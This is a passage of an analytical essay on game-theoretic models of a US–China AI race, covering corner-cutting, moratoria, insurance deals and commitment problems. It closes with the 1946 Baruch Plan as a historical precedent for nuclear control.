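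Surprisingly, the danger in the last row is about seven times as high when teams can see each other's capabilities as when each team knows only its own. A frontrunner that can see its rival cuts corners whenever the rival is less than 1 point behind, which happens 19 percent of the time. A team that knows only its own capability cuts corners when that capability is below 2. The winner is that weak only if both teams are, which happens 4 percent of the time. In the first row, where losing is less painful and corner-cutting can win the race, openness is safer than secrecy because a laggard that sees it is well behind may stop competing so hard.

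Published comparisons of AI systems already show rivals roughly how close they are to each other. On this model, inspectors who reported each side's progress without limiting it could make both sides less careful.

A newer model, from Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026), supports openness instead. Two firms can change their speed at any time, and they risk disaster whenever the better of their systems is ahead of safety research. Restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide new capabilities until release, because a firm that abandons restraint can build a larger lead before its rival responds. Teams in the older model choose once and cannot respond, so information about a rival can frighten them but can't help them enforce an agreement. Governments can respond, so openness probably helps more than the older model suggests, as long as they learn what a rival is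 doing in time.

### Luck

In the 2013 model, the highest score always wins, so two equal rivals who can see each other drop all their precautions, even if e is small. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2023), Emery-Xu, Park and Trager consider this unrealistic because research depends partly on luck. They add a "decisiveness" number that measures how reliably the higher score wins. A country that is 0.2 ahead wins 55 percent of the time when decisiveness is 1 and 88 percent when it is 10.

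If luck matters a lot, cutting corners barely improves a country's chances of winning and is not worth the danger. For two equal rivals with e at 1, their payoffs imply full precautions when decisiveness is 2 or less, a 60 percent chance of disaster when it is 5 and 80 percent when it is 10. Halving e lowers the last two figures to 20 and 60 percent. So the most dangerous races combine a large advantage for the winner, a small gap between rivals and a clear path to the goal. Emery-Xu and colleagues also qualify the result on information, since in their main example public knowledge of capabilities is riskier than private knowledge only when decisiveness is above about 6.

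They see the early history of the atomic bomb as a case of rising decisiveness. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing important results. By 1942 the American and British governments were much surer that they could build one, and American spending rose steeply. In 1945 the United States went ahead with its first test although the physicist Edward Teller had worried that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere. His colleagues had shown that this was improbable, but some remained uneasy until the test was over.

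The danger grows further if the loser's system can also cause a disaster. Each country's precautions then slow only that country, while part of the benefit goes to its rival. Assuming that either system can cause a disaster suits AI better than assuming that only the winner's can, because a laboratory that comes second doesn't usually stop building.

Emery-Xu and colleagues trace a high e to two causes. The first is that the countries may already be enemies. The United States would presumably have taken fewer risks if Britain, not Germany, had been its rival for the bomb. The second is that the technology may be so powerful that losing is disastrous. A country would not take extreme risks to be first with a slightly better tank, even against a bitter enemy. The dominance claim concerns the second cause, so friendlier relations would not fully offset it.

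### Earnings along the way and the date of AGI

Abraham and colleagues ask when a country will speed up. In their model, each of two countries either keeps to a baseline pace or accelerates by taking less care, and one of them will certainly build AGI first. The winner gets A, and the other gets B from adopting what the winner built. If either country accelerates, both face an expected harm, c, from the added danger. A country that keeps to the baseline while its rival accelerates wins with probability x, which is less than one half.

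Accelerating alone raises a country's chance of winning from 0.5 to 1 − x, so it gains (0.5 − x) × (A − B). The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if this gain exceeds c and a trust game if it is less than c.

Suppose A is 100, B is 40, x is 0.3 and c is 15. Accelerating alone gains 0.2 × 60, or 12, which is less than 15, so this is a trust game. If leaders become convinced that second place is worth only 10, the gain rises to 18 and the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Fear of losing could not cause this change in the trust game described at the start, because neither country lost in that game if both held back. Here, one country still wins even if both hold back, only more slowly. The dominance claim therefore damages an agreement to slow down more than it damages an agreement to stop.

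The report then models the countries as choosing repeatedly. In each round, either AGI arrives and the contest ends, or both countries collect earnings from ordinary AI. The report finds that restraint is easier to sustain when AGI looks distant and the baseline pace earns more in the meantime. In the example with B at 10, accelerating alone brings a net gain of 3 if AGI arrives. To cancel that gain, the baseline has to earn only a third of a point more per round if AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving in each round, but 3 points more if the chance is 50 percent.

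Going slowly probably does not earn more than accelerating, since a company with a better model usually attracts more customers. If accelerating earns more before AGI arrives, the effect of timing reverses. Suppose it earns one extra point per round. Then c has to exceed 27 to deter a country from accelerating when the chance of AGI in each round is 10 percent, but only 19 when it is 50 percent. A distant AGI makes racing more attractive because the profits from speed arrive every round, while the disaster comes only at the end. A government that expects AGI soon could therefore have a stronger reason to hold back than one that expects decades of growing sales.

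Threats can also keep both countries to the baseline. Each can promise to go slowly until the other accelerates, and then to accelerate permanently. This works if AGI is unlikely to arrive soon, if both countries do better when both go slowly than when both race, and if each can tell when the other speeds up.

Abraham and colleagues assume that the two governments agree about the gains and the dangers. But the leaders' speeches suggest that Trump sees much less danger than Xi does, so the US may see a prisoner's dilemma while China sees a trust game. In both games, racing is the best response to a rival who races, so if even one government believes the dominance claim, both may race.

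### Whether talk of a race can start one

Governments act on their own estimates of e, so a speech can change e. In his 2017 remark, which Emery-Xu and colleagues quote as the epitome of the view that such races have enormous rewards, Putin told Russians that losing would be terrible. He also gave other governments reason to think that Russia may take risks to avoid losing. If they hurry in response, Russians have new evidence that the race is real.

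In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) separated the dangers of an actual AI race from the dangers of describing AI development as one. They argued that the description could itself encourage people to neglect safety and make conflict more likely, and asked researchers to look for ways of talking about AI that would encourage collaboration. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019) added that race thinking makes dialogue between research groups less likely even if it is "a mere narrative". More recently, Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging* reported on a set of essays from Cambridge University whose contributors thought the race story's accuracy mattered less than its potential to become self-fulfilling.

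American politicians and companies use this language when they argue about regulation. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes a House Republican who said "we are in an arms race with China for artificial intelligence", and it blames such talk for weakening domestic safeguards. Leading Democrats also say they want to beat China, though they are more likely to add that well-designed rules can help. Industry witnesses often appealed to national rivalry in the congressional hearings of 2023 and 2024, according to *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026). One witness, Rijul Gupta of the company DeepMedia AI, warned Congress against adopting the regulations that China had put in place. Trump argued in July 2026 that America should avoid strict controls because China had virtually none. Gupta and Trump reached the same conclusion from opposite claims about China, so the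 conclusion probably came before the claims.

Some of those who spread the story also had a commercial interest in it. In January 2025, the day after he attended Trump's inauguration, Alexandr Wang of the data company Scale AI took out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling the president that "America Must Win the AI War", according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. Later that year he co-wrote the proposal for mutual assured AI malfunction. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes critics who call the US–China race largely a fiction, promoted almost entirely in the West, and say the real race is between American companies. But it also quotes journalists who found Joe Biden's senior officials "unusually blunt in private" about keeping China from getting there first, so those officials were not saying it only to please voters.

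This evidence doesn't show what Washington would have done without the talk of a race. The closest thing to a test came in May 2026, when Trump backed away from reviewing new models, a retreat that lasted only weeks. Fear of losing delayed the policy, but the models' growing abilities had put it on the agenda and kept it there.

Public opinion has moved even less. Roussel and colleagues cite a 2025 poll in which 64 percent of Americans said nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. Those respondents might answer differently if they were sure China would go ahead anyway.

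Role-playing exercises suggest that people can fall into a race without much prompting. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) reports that players of a game about AI development were constantly tempted to treat it as a race. When they reached hasty agreements, somebody often broke them in the closing minutes. But players know when a game is about to end and have little to lose by cheating just before it does, while governments rarely know when a real race is about to end.

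### The objection that governments watch capabilities

A sceptic would say that governments look at what their rivals can do and largely ignore what they say. China's plan to lead the world in AI came before Putin's remark, so the remark can't have prompted it. The space race also supports this view. The US government knew in the 1950s that the Soviet Union had a satellite programme, but President Eisenhower gave the American one low priority until the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957. The United States had its own satellite in orbit four months later.

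The missile race of the same years is harder for the sceptic to explain. Emery-Xu and colleagues write that the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", hoping the Americans would decide they were too far behind and give way. The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States hurried to build more missiles. In 1961 it learned that the Soviet Union had only 4 intercontinental missiles to its own 40. By 1965 the United States had more than 1,000. The Air Force's own mistaken estimates also contributed to the build-up, but the boast had an effect because the Americans could not check it.

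A country's AI capabilities are hard for a rival to observe, as Soviet missiles were in 1957 and Sputnik was not. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and that tests of its abilities are imprecise and often wrong. Unreleased models are even harder to judge. With less evidence of what a rival can do, a government finds it harder to dismiss the rival's boasts about winning. Publishing credible test results could calm a rival that has overestimated the other side, as an honest count of Soviet missiles might have done, but it could also alarm a rival that discovers it is only slightly behind.

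## When self-interest favours stopping together

Fear of losing to a rival pushes a government to race, but fear of losing control of superintelligence can make it want a halt, even if it has no goodwill towards that rival. In May 2026 Roussel and colleagues published a model of a moratorium that quantifies how strong the fear of disaster has to be.

### A model of a moratorium

Two countries each choose once whether to race or pause. Racing makes a country faster, but if a racing country wins, there is a 15 percent chance that its system escapes control. Pausing removes that danger. Each country's best choice then depends on four quantities.

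- The capability gap is the frontrunner's lead, which is 0 when the two countries are level.
- The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0 to 1. Winning safely is worth 1 and losing safely is worth 1 − W, so the loser gets nothing when W is 1.
- The cost of uncontrolled superintelligence, C, is measured on the same scale. A disaster is worth −C to both countries, and C can be greater than 1.
- Technological uncertainty, σ, is how loosely capability decides the winner. When σ is close to 0, even a tiny lead guarantees victory.

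If both countries make the same choice, the frontrunner loses with probability 1/(1 + exp(gap/σ)), where exp(x) means 2.718 to the power x. Otherwise the laggard loses. A country that races while its rival pauses gains 0.15 on the capability scale. Call a country's chance of losing when both make the same choice L. The country does better to pause in these cases:

- If its rival pauses: C is at least (W/0.15) × (1 − exp(−0.15/σ)) × L − 1.
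- If its rival races: C is at least (0.85 × W/0.15) × (exp(0.15/σ) − 1) × L − 1.

These thresholds lead to four possible outcomes, which Roussel and colleagues call "worlds".

| World | What the countries do |
|---|---|
| Safe Harmony | Both pause, and this is the only equilibrium |
| Preemption | Both race, and this is the only equilibrium |
| Trust | Each pauses if it expects the other to pause, and races if it expects the other to race |
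| Subversion | The frontrunner pauses and the laggard races alone |

### Two equal rivals

Suppose the countries are level, σ is 0.1 and W is 1. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of losing. A country will pause alongside a rival that pauses if C is above 6.67 × 0.777 × 0.5 − 1, or about 1.6. It will pause even while its rival races if C is above about 8.9. So both race if C is below 1.6, and both pause if it is above 8.9. Between those values they are in a trust game, in which each pauses only if the other does.

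The payoffs themselves confirm this. A country that races against a pausing rival wins 82 percent of the time, which gives the following values at three levels of C:

| What a country gets | C = 1 | C = 3 | C = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| It races and its rival pauses | 0.57 | 0.33 | −0.53 |
| It pauses and its rival races | 0.06 | −0.19 | −1.04 |
| Both race | 0.28 | −0.03 | −1.08 |

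When C is 1, racing is better whatever the rival does, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. When C is 3, each country prefers to copy the other. When C is 10, pausing is slightly better even against a rival that races.

*The Selfish Moratorium*, an essay by the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, explains the model in plain language, but its claim that a moratorium becomes stable because the expected payoff of racing turns negative isn't quite right. When C is 3, racing alone still has a positive payoff, but a country does better to pause if its rival pauses. If both countries are racing, neither would stop alone, even though mutual racing has a negative payoff, because stopping alone is worse.

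If W falls to 0.5, so that the loser keeps half of what the winner gets, the thresholds drop to about 0.3 and 3.9. Two governments that put C at 1 would then be in a trust game. If they came to believe the dominance claim and raised W to 1, they would both race. Believing the dominance claim therefore makes agreement harder, unless the fear of catastrophe also grows.

The drop from winning to disaster is 1 + C, and the drop from winning to losing is W. Both formulas depend only on the ratio (1 + C)/W, which is the inverse of what Armstrong and colleagues call enmity, so a greater fear of losing has to be matched by a proportionally greater fear of disaster to keep the ratio the same. For equal rivals, a mutual pause becomes possible when the ratio reaches 2.6 and certain when it reaches 9.9. In the invented payoffs used earlier for the American case, the ratio is 3, just inside the trust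 game. If the American government decided that losing was worth −30 instead of −10, the ratio would fall to 1.5 and the government would race.

Some officials may have a ratio close to 1. Rendall and colleagues quote Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, who recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and warn that similar reasoning could lead officials to accept a double-digit risk of losing control.

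More uncertainty makes self-interest more likely to favour stopping together. If σ doubles to 0.2 and W stays at 1, the thresholds fall from 1.6 and 8.9 to about 0.8 and 2.2, in line with what Emery-Xu and colleagues found about luck. Roussel and colleagues describe σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible at all, but in their formulas somebody always wins, so σ works more like luck than like doubt about whether superintelligence is possible.

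### When one country is ahead

If the frontrunner has a lead of 0.2, with σ still at 0.1 and W still at 1, it wins 88 percent of the time when both countries make the same choice. It never wants to break a mutual pause, and it pauses even against a racing laggard once C reaches about 1.4. The laggard has more to gain from speed, so it races against a pausing frontrunner until C reaches about 3.6.

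Both therefore race when C is below 1.4, and both pause when it is above 3.6. Between those values, only the laggard races, which raises its chance of winning from 12 to 38 percent and creates a disaster risk of nearly 6 percent. The frontrunner still pauses because racing too would raise that risk to 15 percent.

The lead makes a pause certain once C reaches 3.6, compared with 8.9 at parity. But when C is between 1.6 and 3.6, equal rivals could agree to pause, while these two cannot because the laggard refuses. When both countries pause in this model, one of them still builds superintelligence, but safely, and the odds remain 88 to 12 in the leader's favour. A laggard that signs such a moratorium therefore accepts an 88% chance of defeat in exchange for safety.

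### The 15 percent and other assumptions

Roussel and colleagues base the 15 percent on surveys of researchers. In one survey of more than 2,700, between 38 and 51 percent saw at least a 10 percent chance of a catastrophe such as permanent loss of control. Respondents to an older survey put the chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome at 31 percent. Median estimates for human extinction are closer to 5 percent. The 15 percent is a judgement somewhere among these figures. But the researchers were estimating the danger of AI in general, whereas the model should include only the extra danger of racing compared with pausing. If a careful project still had a 5 percent chance of disaster, part of the 15 percent would remain during a pause.

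In the formulas, a country that takes more risk also automatically gains more speed. For equal rivals with W at 1, raising the risk from 5 to 30 percent lowers the threshold for a mutual pause from about 2.9 to 0.6, but raises the threshold for pausing alone from about 5.2 to 21.3. If the risk rises to 30 percent but the gain in speed stays at 0.15, both thresholds fall, to about 0.3 and 3.1. The result therefore depends on how much speed a country really gains by skipping precautions, which nobody has measured well.

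The model by Roussel and colleagues also has each government choose only once. Real governments can pause, watch what happens and change their minds. This lets them punish cheating, but it also lets them abandon a pause when further safety work seems to bring little. Roussel and colleagues expect a third player to make a moratorium harder. Their model also leaves out elections, although an American president with a four-year term may care more about growth before the next vote than about a disaster ten years away. Only the winner's system can cause a disaster in the model, as in the one by Armstrong and colleagues.

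The KU Leuven essay argues that a moratorium is becoming more likely, citing signs that people fear loss of control more than they did. More than 30,000 people signed an open letter in March 2023 that called for a six-month pause on the most powerful systems. Joe Biden issued an order on AI safety that October, and 28 countries signed the Bletchley Declaration in November, which raised concerns about catastrophic risks. But these government actions came before Trump made dominance official policy, so they show little about how the present administration weighs the risk of disaster against the risk of losing the race. The essay concedes that the major powers still seem to expect more gain than loss from racing.

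### Insurance against losing

Besides a mutual pause, countries could agree that nobody will dominate and that everyone will share in what AI brings. In the model, one side wins even when both pause, so the model doesn't cover such a deal. Like someone insuring a house, a government might give something up in this deal to rule out a ruinous loss.

Suppose a state values dominance at 10, subjection at −20 and the shared outcome of stopping together at 2. If its chance of winning is p, the expected value of racing is 10p − 20(1 − p), or 30p − 20. This exceeds 2 only when p is above about 73 percent. A state with an even chance of winning expects −5 from racing, so it should agree to stop. This holds even without the threat of a disaster, because the state would lose more from subjection than it would gain from dominance.

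A risk of catastrophe strengthens the case for a deal. If a race has a 5 percent chance of ending in a catastrophe worth −50, the state should refuse the deal only if its chance of winning, provided there is no catastrophe, is above 82 percent. If the risk is 15 percent, it should accept the deal even if it is sure to beat its rival. Distrust weakens the case. A 10 percent chance that the rival cheats and wins lowers the value of the deal from 2 to −0.2. The state should then refuse if its chance of winning is above 66 percent, assuming no risk of catastrophe.

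Two countries' true chances of winning cannot add up to more than 100 percent, so at most one of them has good reason to refuse the deal. But if each believes it has a 75 percent chance, both will turn it down. This could easily happen with AI because, as Rendall and colleagues point out, governments are likely to reach different conclusions about how AI affects the balance of power.

The insurance argument appeals most to the country that is behind. In this example, one country has an 80 percent chance of winning and its rival has a 20 percent chance. A third option is a permanent freeze, in which the frontrunner stays ahead without dominating. The values for the freeze, like the others, are invented.

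| | Frontrunner | Laggard |
|---|---|---|
| Race | 4 | −14 |
| Share the outcome | 2 | 2 |
| Freeze the ranking | 5 | 0 |

The laggard would gain 16 points by sharing, while the frontrunner would lose 2. The frontrunner does best under a freeze, which the laggard also prefers to a race. But the laggard has less reason to trust a freeze, because if it breaks down, the race resumes with the frontrunner still ahead. If the chance of a breakdown is 50%, the freeze is worth −7 to the laggard, well below the value of an equal share. This is why the willing party was the frontrunner in the moratorium model but is the laggard here.

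A sharing deal is also easiest to reach before anyone knows who will win. As one country pulls clearly ahead, it has less need to insure against losing. It might still agree if it came to fear the technology itself, or if its rival offered something in return, such as market access or concessions in another dispute.

### Promises that a stronger state can break

Even if a frontrunner sincerely promises to share, the laggard may have good reason not to believe it. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. James Fearon used it in a 1995 article to explain why states sometimes fight even when a settlement would leave both better off. A state that is about to become stronger can promise not to exploit its strength, but nothing will force it to keep that promise later. Its rival may therefore prefer to fight before the balance shifts. Robert Powell developed the argument in 2006 and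 traced several apparently different causes of war to large, rapid shifts in power.

Suppose two countries divide gains worth 10 a year. If the laggard attacks now and wrecks the frontrunner's project, the laggard will get 4 a year and the frontrunner 3, with the rest lost in the fighting. If the laggard does nothing, in two years the frontrunner will be strong enough to leave it only 1 a year. Both would do better with an equal split of 5 a year each than with an attack, but the laggard can't trust the frontrunner to keep sharing once it is that strong. Over ten years, an attack brings the laggard 40. Even if the frontrunner hands over all 10 in each of the first two years, waiting brings the laggard only 28, with 20 from those years and 8 from the next eight.

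If the shift took six years, the frontrunner could pay 7 a year in the meantime. The laggard would then get 42 + 4 = 46 and have no reason to attack. Slow changes in power leave time for compensation. The dominance claim is most plausible if AI brings a sudden leap, which is also when promises are least credible.

This is a problem for any plan in which one country builds superintelligence first and shares it afterwards. Putin's 2017 promise to share Russian AI if Russia took the lead has this weakness. A believable deal would have to divide control before any country became dominant, or keep the frontrunner from getting that far ahead.

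Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think preventive war is particularly plausible when a country cannot credibly commit not to use AGI to dominate others. Rendall and colleagues give some reasons to doubt that a state would start such a war. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, an attack may not destroy the rival's programme, and it is hard to imagine one nuclear power attacking another over activity that looks harmless. But they add that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and that a visible intelligence explosion would make an attack more likely.

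They also mention that AGI itself might solve this problem by enabling countries to make binding commitments, for instance by running a system that neither side could secretly override. But the country that is behind needs the guarantee before its rival has AGI, and power might already have shifted by the time the technology could provide one.

### Why winning may not bring safety

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman start from the assumptions behind the case for racing. They assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this, act rationally and put their own survival first. They argue that, under these assumptions, a country that tries to win the race faces three dangers in turn.

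The first danger is war, because a rival that knows defeat means subjection has reason to attack the project before it is finished. A country could avoid this if its rivals did not understand what was at stake, but then it would have no need to race them. Secrecy would be difficult because a project of this size uses huge data centres, large amounts of power and many researchers, and even the Manhattan Project leaked to the Soviet Union. Rivals might also hold off because they expected to win, but then the race would be close and nobody would have time to spare for safety. Spying adds to the frontrunner's problems, since rivals keep up if it works and have more reason to attack if it fails.

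A system that could overpower every other military would also threaten its owner's survival if the owner lost control of it. The very fast progress needed for such a lead would make losing control more likely.

The last danger is political, because winning the race would make a coup much easier. The few people who controlled such a system would have as great an advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign armies. Even a country that raced to protect democracy might therefore lose its own. This danger deters leaders less than the other two, because those who decide whether to race may expect to be among the few in control.

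Katzke and Futerman conclude that the countries are in a trust game. In their illustrative payoffs, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race, while a country that races alone gets 2 and one that holds back alone gets 0. A country with these payoffs should hold back if it thinks its rival is more than 11 percent likely to do the same. They therefore argue that inspections need not be perfect and that a treaty would need little enforcement.

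The 11 percent figure depends heavily on scoring holding back alone at 0. Katzke and Futerman say that a survival-minded state regards being at an enemy's mercy as a worst case, so the score should be far lower. If it is −100 and nothing else changes, the country has to be 93 percent sure that its rival will hold back too. If mutual racing also scores very badly, say −90 because it probably ends in war or loss of control, the figure is 56 percent. So inspections can be loose only if mutual racing is nearly as bad as holding back alone.

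Their conclusion also depends on states wanting safety more than supremacy. A government that puts survival first gains little by racing against a rival that has stopped, but one that wants dominance for its own sake might race anyway.

Katzke and Futerman assume in one example that subjection and loss of control are equally bad, which makes the ratio of the two drops 1. With that ratio, Roussel and colleagues' formulas imply that equal rivals would race at a 15 percent risk of disaster. A mutual pause would become possible only at a risk of about 50 percent, which is also each country's chance of losing if both pause. Katzke and Futerman's argument therefore depends on the danger of war as well as the danger of losing control.

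### Restraint with benefits of its own

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that countries face a trust game, partly because they doubt that AI would bring the dominance Katzke and Futerman assume. The table below shows their final payoffs beside the other two sets. A country should hold back if the chance that its rival will hold back is above the figure in the last column.

| | Both hold back | Race alone | Hold back alone | Both race | Chance needed |
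|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Katzke and Futerman | 10 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 11% |
| Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 33% |
| Roussel and colleagues, equal rivals, W = 1, C = 3 | 0.50 | 0.33 | −0.19 | −0.03 | 48% |

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn readers not to place much weight on their numbers beyond the order they fall in, so the 33 percent is only an illustration. The order is enough to show that mutual restraint is an equilibrium, but not how much trust a government needs.

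They give several reasons for assigning a low value to mutual racing. They list five largely independent dangers, including misuse by whoever controls AGI and a gradual transfer of power to AI systems that individually behave as intended. Solving the technical problem of control removes only one of the five. The others also need laws, institutions and political agreements, which take time to build. Racing weakens safety research too. A test that reveals a dangerous system is of little use if competition keeps the developer from stopping, and if development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of systems.

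The high value for mutual restraint is harder to defend. It assumes that rivals who stop racing will also cooperate in useful ways, such as developing safety techniques together and preventing misuse. Two hostile countries might only stop racing and inspect each other's data centres, which would not produce the extra benefit this trust game depends on.

They take no position on what a country should do if it is certain its rival will race regardless. They think that certainty is unrealistic, because a country's own restraint makes its rival less likely to race. The claim is plausible for a rival that races out of fear, but one that wants supremacy may see restraint as an opening.

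### Restraint over time

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh also work out when restraint can last between two firms that can respond to each other's moves. In their model, safety research advances at a fixed pace, slower than full-speed development, and the firms are in danger whenever the better system is ahead of safety research. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Until then, a firm earns more as its own systems improve and less as its rival's improve.

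The firms can race indefinitely or pace themselves by developing AI only as fast as safety research advances. Let g be the speed of safety research as a share of full speed, α the rate at which full-speed development raises a firm's own profit, and β the rate at which it lowers the rival's. What is stable then depends on the yearly danger that racing firms face.

- Below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms cannot sustain pacing.
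- From there to (1 − g)α, both racing and pacing are equilibria.
- Above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and permanent racing is not.

Suppose safety research moves at half of full speed, α is 20 percent a year and β is 10 percent. Pacing is impossible if the danger is below 5 percent a year. Between 5 and 10 percent, either racing or pacing can last, as in a trust game. Above 10 percent, a leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does. If safety research speeds up to 80 percent of full speed, the cutoffs drop to 2 and 4 percent, because firms that wait for it give up less growth. Governments that want restraint can therefore make it easier by paying for safety research.

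The threat of permanent racing, which Abraham and colleagues also describe, can keep the firms pacing in the middle range, but the threat is weaker when they can hide their progress. In the same example, if the danger is 7 percent a year and firms discount future profits at 30 percent a year, pacing survives as long as firms can hide new capabilities for no more than about two years. If the danger is 5.5 percent, that limit falls to about five months.

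Fudenberg and Koh say their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China, but a country's fear of dominance does not fit the model easily. When β rises, so that a rival's progress hurts more, the lower cutoff falls and pacing becomes easier to sustain, because racing together is less profitable and a rival that can respond at once never falls behind. In the example, raising β from 10 to 15 percent halves the cutoff to 2.5 percent. But the race in the model never ends, and a lead brings higher profits without the power to stop the other side from competing. If the dominance claim is true, a country might win before its rival could respond, and the threat of future racing would not deter it.

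In the model, a firm that is slightly ahead, with systems level with safety research, also has to give up its lead. It keeps to the safe pace while its rival catches up at full speed, and then both move together. Firms would do this for the sake of long-run profit, but a government that believes it leads by a lot, and wants to keep the lead, would probably find these terms much worse than a freeze. If systems are already far ahead of safety research, the leader races for ever, so restraint that would have worked early may be impossible later.

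### What carries each result

All these works find conditions under which a country does better to hold back if its rival does the same, though both countries may still race out of mutual distrust. They differ over why racing alone should be unattractive. For Roussel and colleagues, the reason is that disaster is much worse than defeat. Katzke and Futerman rely on the danger of war and on governments wanting survival more than supremacy. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's argument requires cooperation to bring benefits, and Fudenberg and Koh's requires rivals to be able to detect a breach and respond in time.

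These reasons can't all apply at full strength at once. Katzke and Futerman's argument is strongest if the dominance claim is true, because only then would a rival risk war to stop a project, while Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's is strongest if the claim is doubtful. If governments stop believing in dominance, they have less reason to fear an attack and less need to protect themselves from subjection. They would still have reason to fear losing control, which does not depend on who wins, and would still gain from working together.

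## Nuclear control after 1945 as a precedent

Nuclear weapons are the closest historical test of whether fear of a rival's dominance can lead countries to agree on limits. In 1945 only the United States had the atomic bomb, which some American officials saw as "the winning weapon". In 1946 the United States and the Soviet Union each proposed a plan to abolish it, and neither accepted the other's. The agreements they reached in 1963 and 1968 were much narrower.

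### The Baruch Plan

American officials who expected a short monopoly had the most reason to trade it away. In September 1944 Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who directed the government's wartime science, thought the American and British lead would last three or four years at most, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. A year later Stimson, in *Memorandum by the Secretary of War (Stimson) to President Truman*, warned of a "secret armament race of a rather desperate character". He thought the Soviet Union might need four to twenty years to learn to make a bomb, but he cared less about the date than about whether the Soviets would be willing partners by then.

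In March 1946 a group of advisers, including the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, set out a plan for international control in the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, which Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) describe in *International Control of Powerful Technology*. The advisers thought inspections alone would not be enough if governments ran their own dangerous plants. They wanted a United Nations authority to own the world's uranium and every plant that could help make a bomb, so that anyone else who ran such a plant would plainly be cheating. The authority would spread its plants among several countries. If the arrangement collapsed, no country would have them all, which eased the commitment problem a little.

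On 14 June 1946, the financier Bernard Baruch presented a revised plan to the 12-country UN Atomic Energy Commission. His speech, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), proposed an international authority that would own or manage all atomic activities "potentially dangerous to world security", and license and inspect the rest. The authority would also have the sole right to research atomic explosives, because Baruch thought only the best-informed body in the field could recognise a violation.

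His main addition was "immediate, swift, and sure punishment", which no great power could block with its veto in the UN Security Council. He worried about time, estimating that a country that seized one of the authority's plants might build a bomb within 12 months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only once the controls were working.

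### The Soviet reply and the vote

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed a treaty that reversed the order. The Marxists Internet Archive has the text.

| | Baruch Plan | Soviet draft |
|---|---|---|
| First step | Set up controls and survey the world's uranium | Ban the bomb and destroy all stocks within three months |
| Later step | The United States gives up its bombs | Governments discuss how to check compliance |
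| Dangerous plants | Belong to or answer to the international authority | Stay with governments |
| Punishment | Fixed in the treaty, with no veto | Under each country's own laws, with the veto intact |
| If it collapsed halfway | The United States has its bombs and knows where the Soviet uranium is | The United States has no bombs and cannot tell whether others are making them |

On 30 December the commission adopted a report built on Baruch's principles by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Kihss (1946), in a newspaper report reprinted in *1946*, called this a triumph for the American plan. But the commission could only make recommendations to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control* describes the plan as "a dead letter" by early 1947. Support for the American position was also weaker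 than the vote suggests. Shortly before the vote, Time's *Atomic Age* reported that Britain, Canada and the Netherlands disliked Washington's inflexibility, and that only Australia and Brazil still backed Baruch's demand for an immediate showdown.

### Why it failed

Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, objected to the order of steps in the Baruch Plan. Zaidi and Dafoe quote his remark that the Soviet Union had only "two cards", American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium. The plan would have made it reveal both early on, while the United States kept its bombs, bombers and bases. The United States could then have withdrawn and lost little, which Zaidi and Dafoe call a hidden American veto. In a July 1946 letter to Truman, *Achieving an Atmosphere of Mutual Trust and Confidence*, Wallace asked how Americans would feel if only Russia had the bomb, and pointed out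 that the United States was still making and testing bombs during the negotiations. Truman later asked him to resign.

Smaller steps might have helped, but the two sides had different things to trade. The United States could have dismantled its bombs a few at a time, while the Soviet Union mostly had secrets to offer, which it couldn't take back if the United States broke its word. Inspectors who learned enough to reassure Washington would also have learned which Soviet sites to bomb.

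The Security Council veto took up much of the debate, but it was probably the least important issue. Zaidi and Dafoe note that the only real punishment for a great power would have been war, and a Soviet veto could not have prevented one.

Another explanation is that Stalin meant to get the bomb whatever anyone offered. He had begun a crash programme in August 1945. In October 1946 the Soviet diplomat A. A. Sobolev privately told one of Baruch's aides that his country wanted to pursue its policies "without any interference or control from the outside". The Department of Energy's history concludes that neither side showed any willingness to change its position.

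In the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, the historian David Holloway uses Stalin's cables to show that Stalin approved a proposal for permanent international inspection in November 1946. The details that the Soviet delegation proposed in June 1947 included access for inspectors to any nuclear plant and special inspections where they suspected a breach. But one of the delegation's own scientists had urged a more active stance because opposing all inspection made the Soviet position look weak. Holloway doesn't take the offers as proof that Stalin thought an agreement possible or even desirable.

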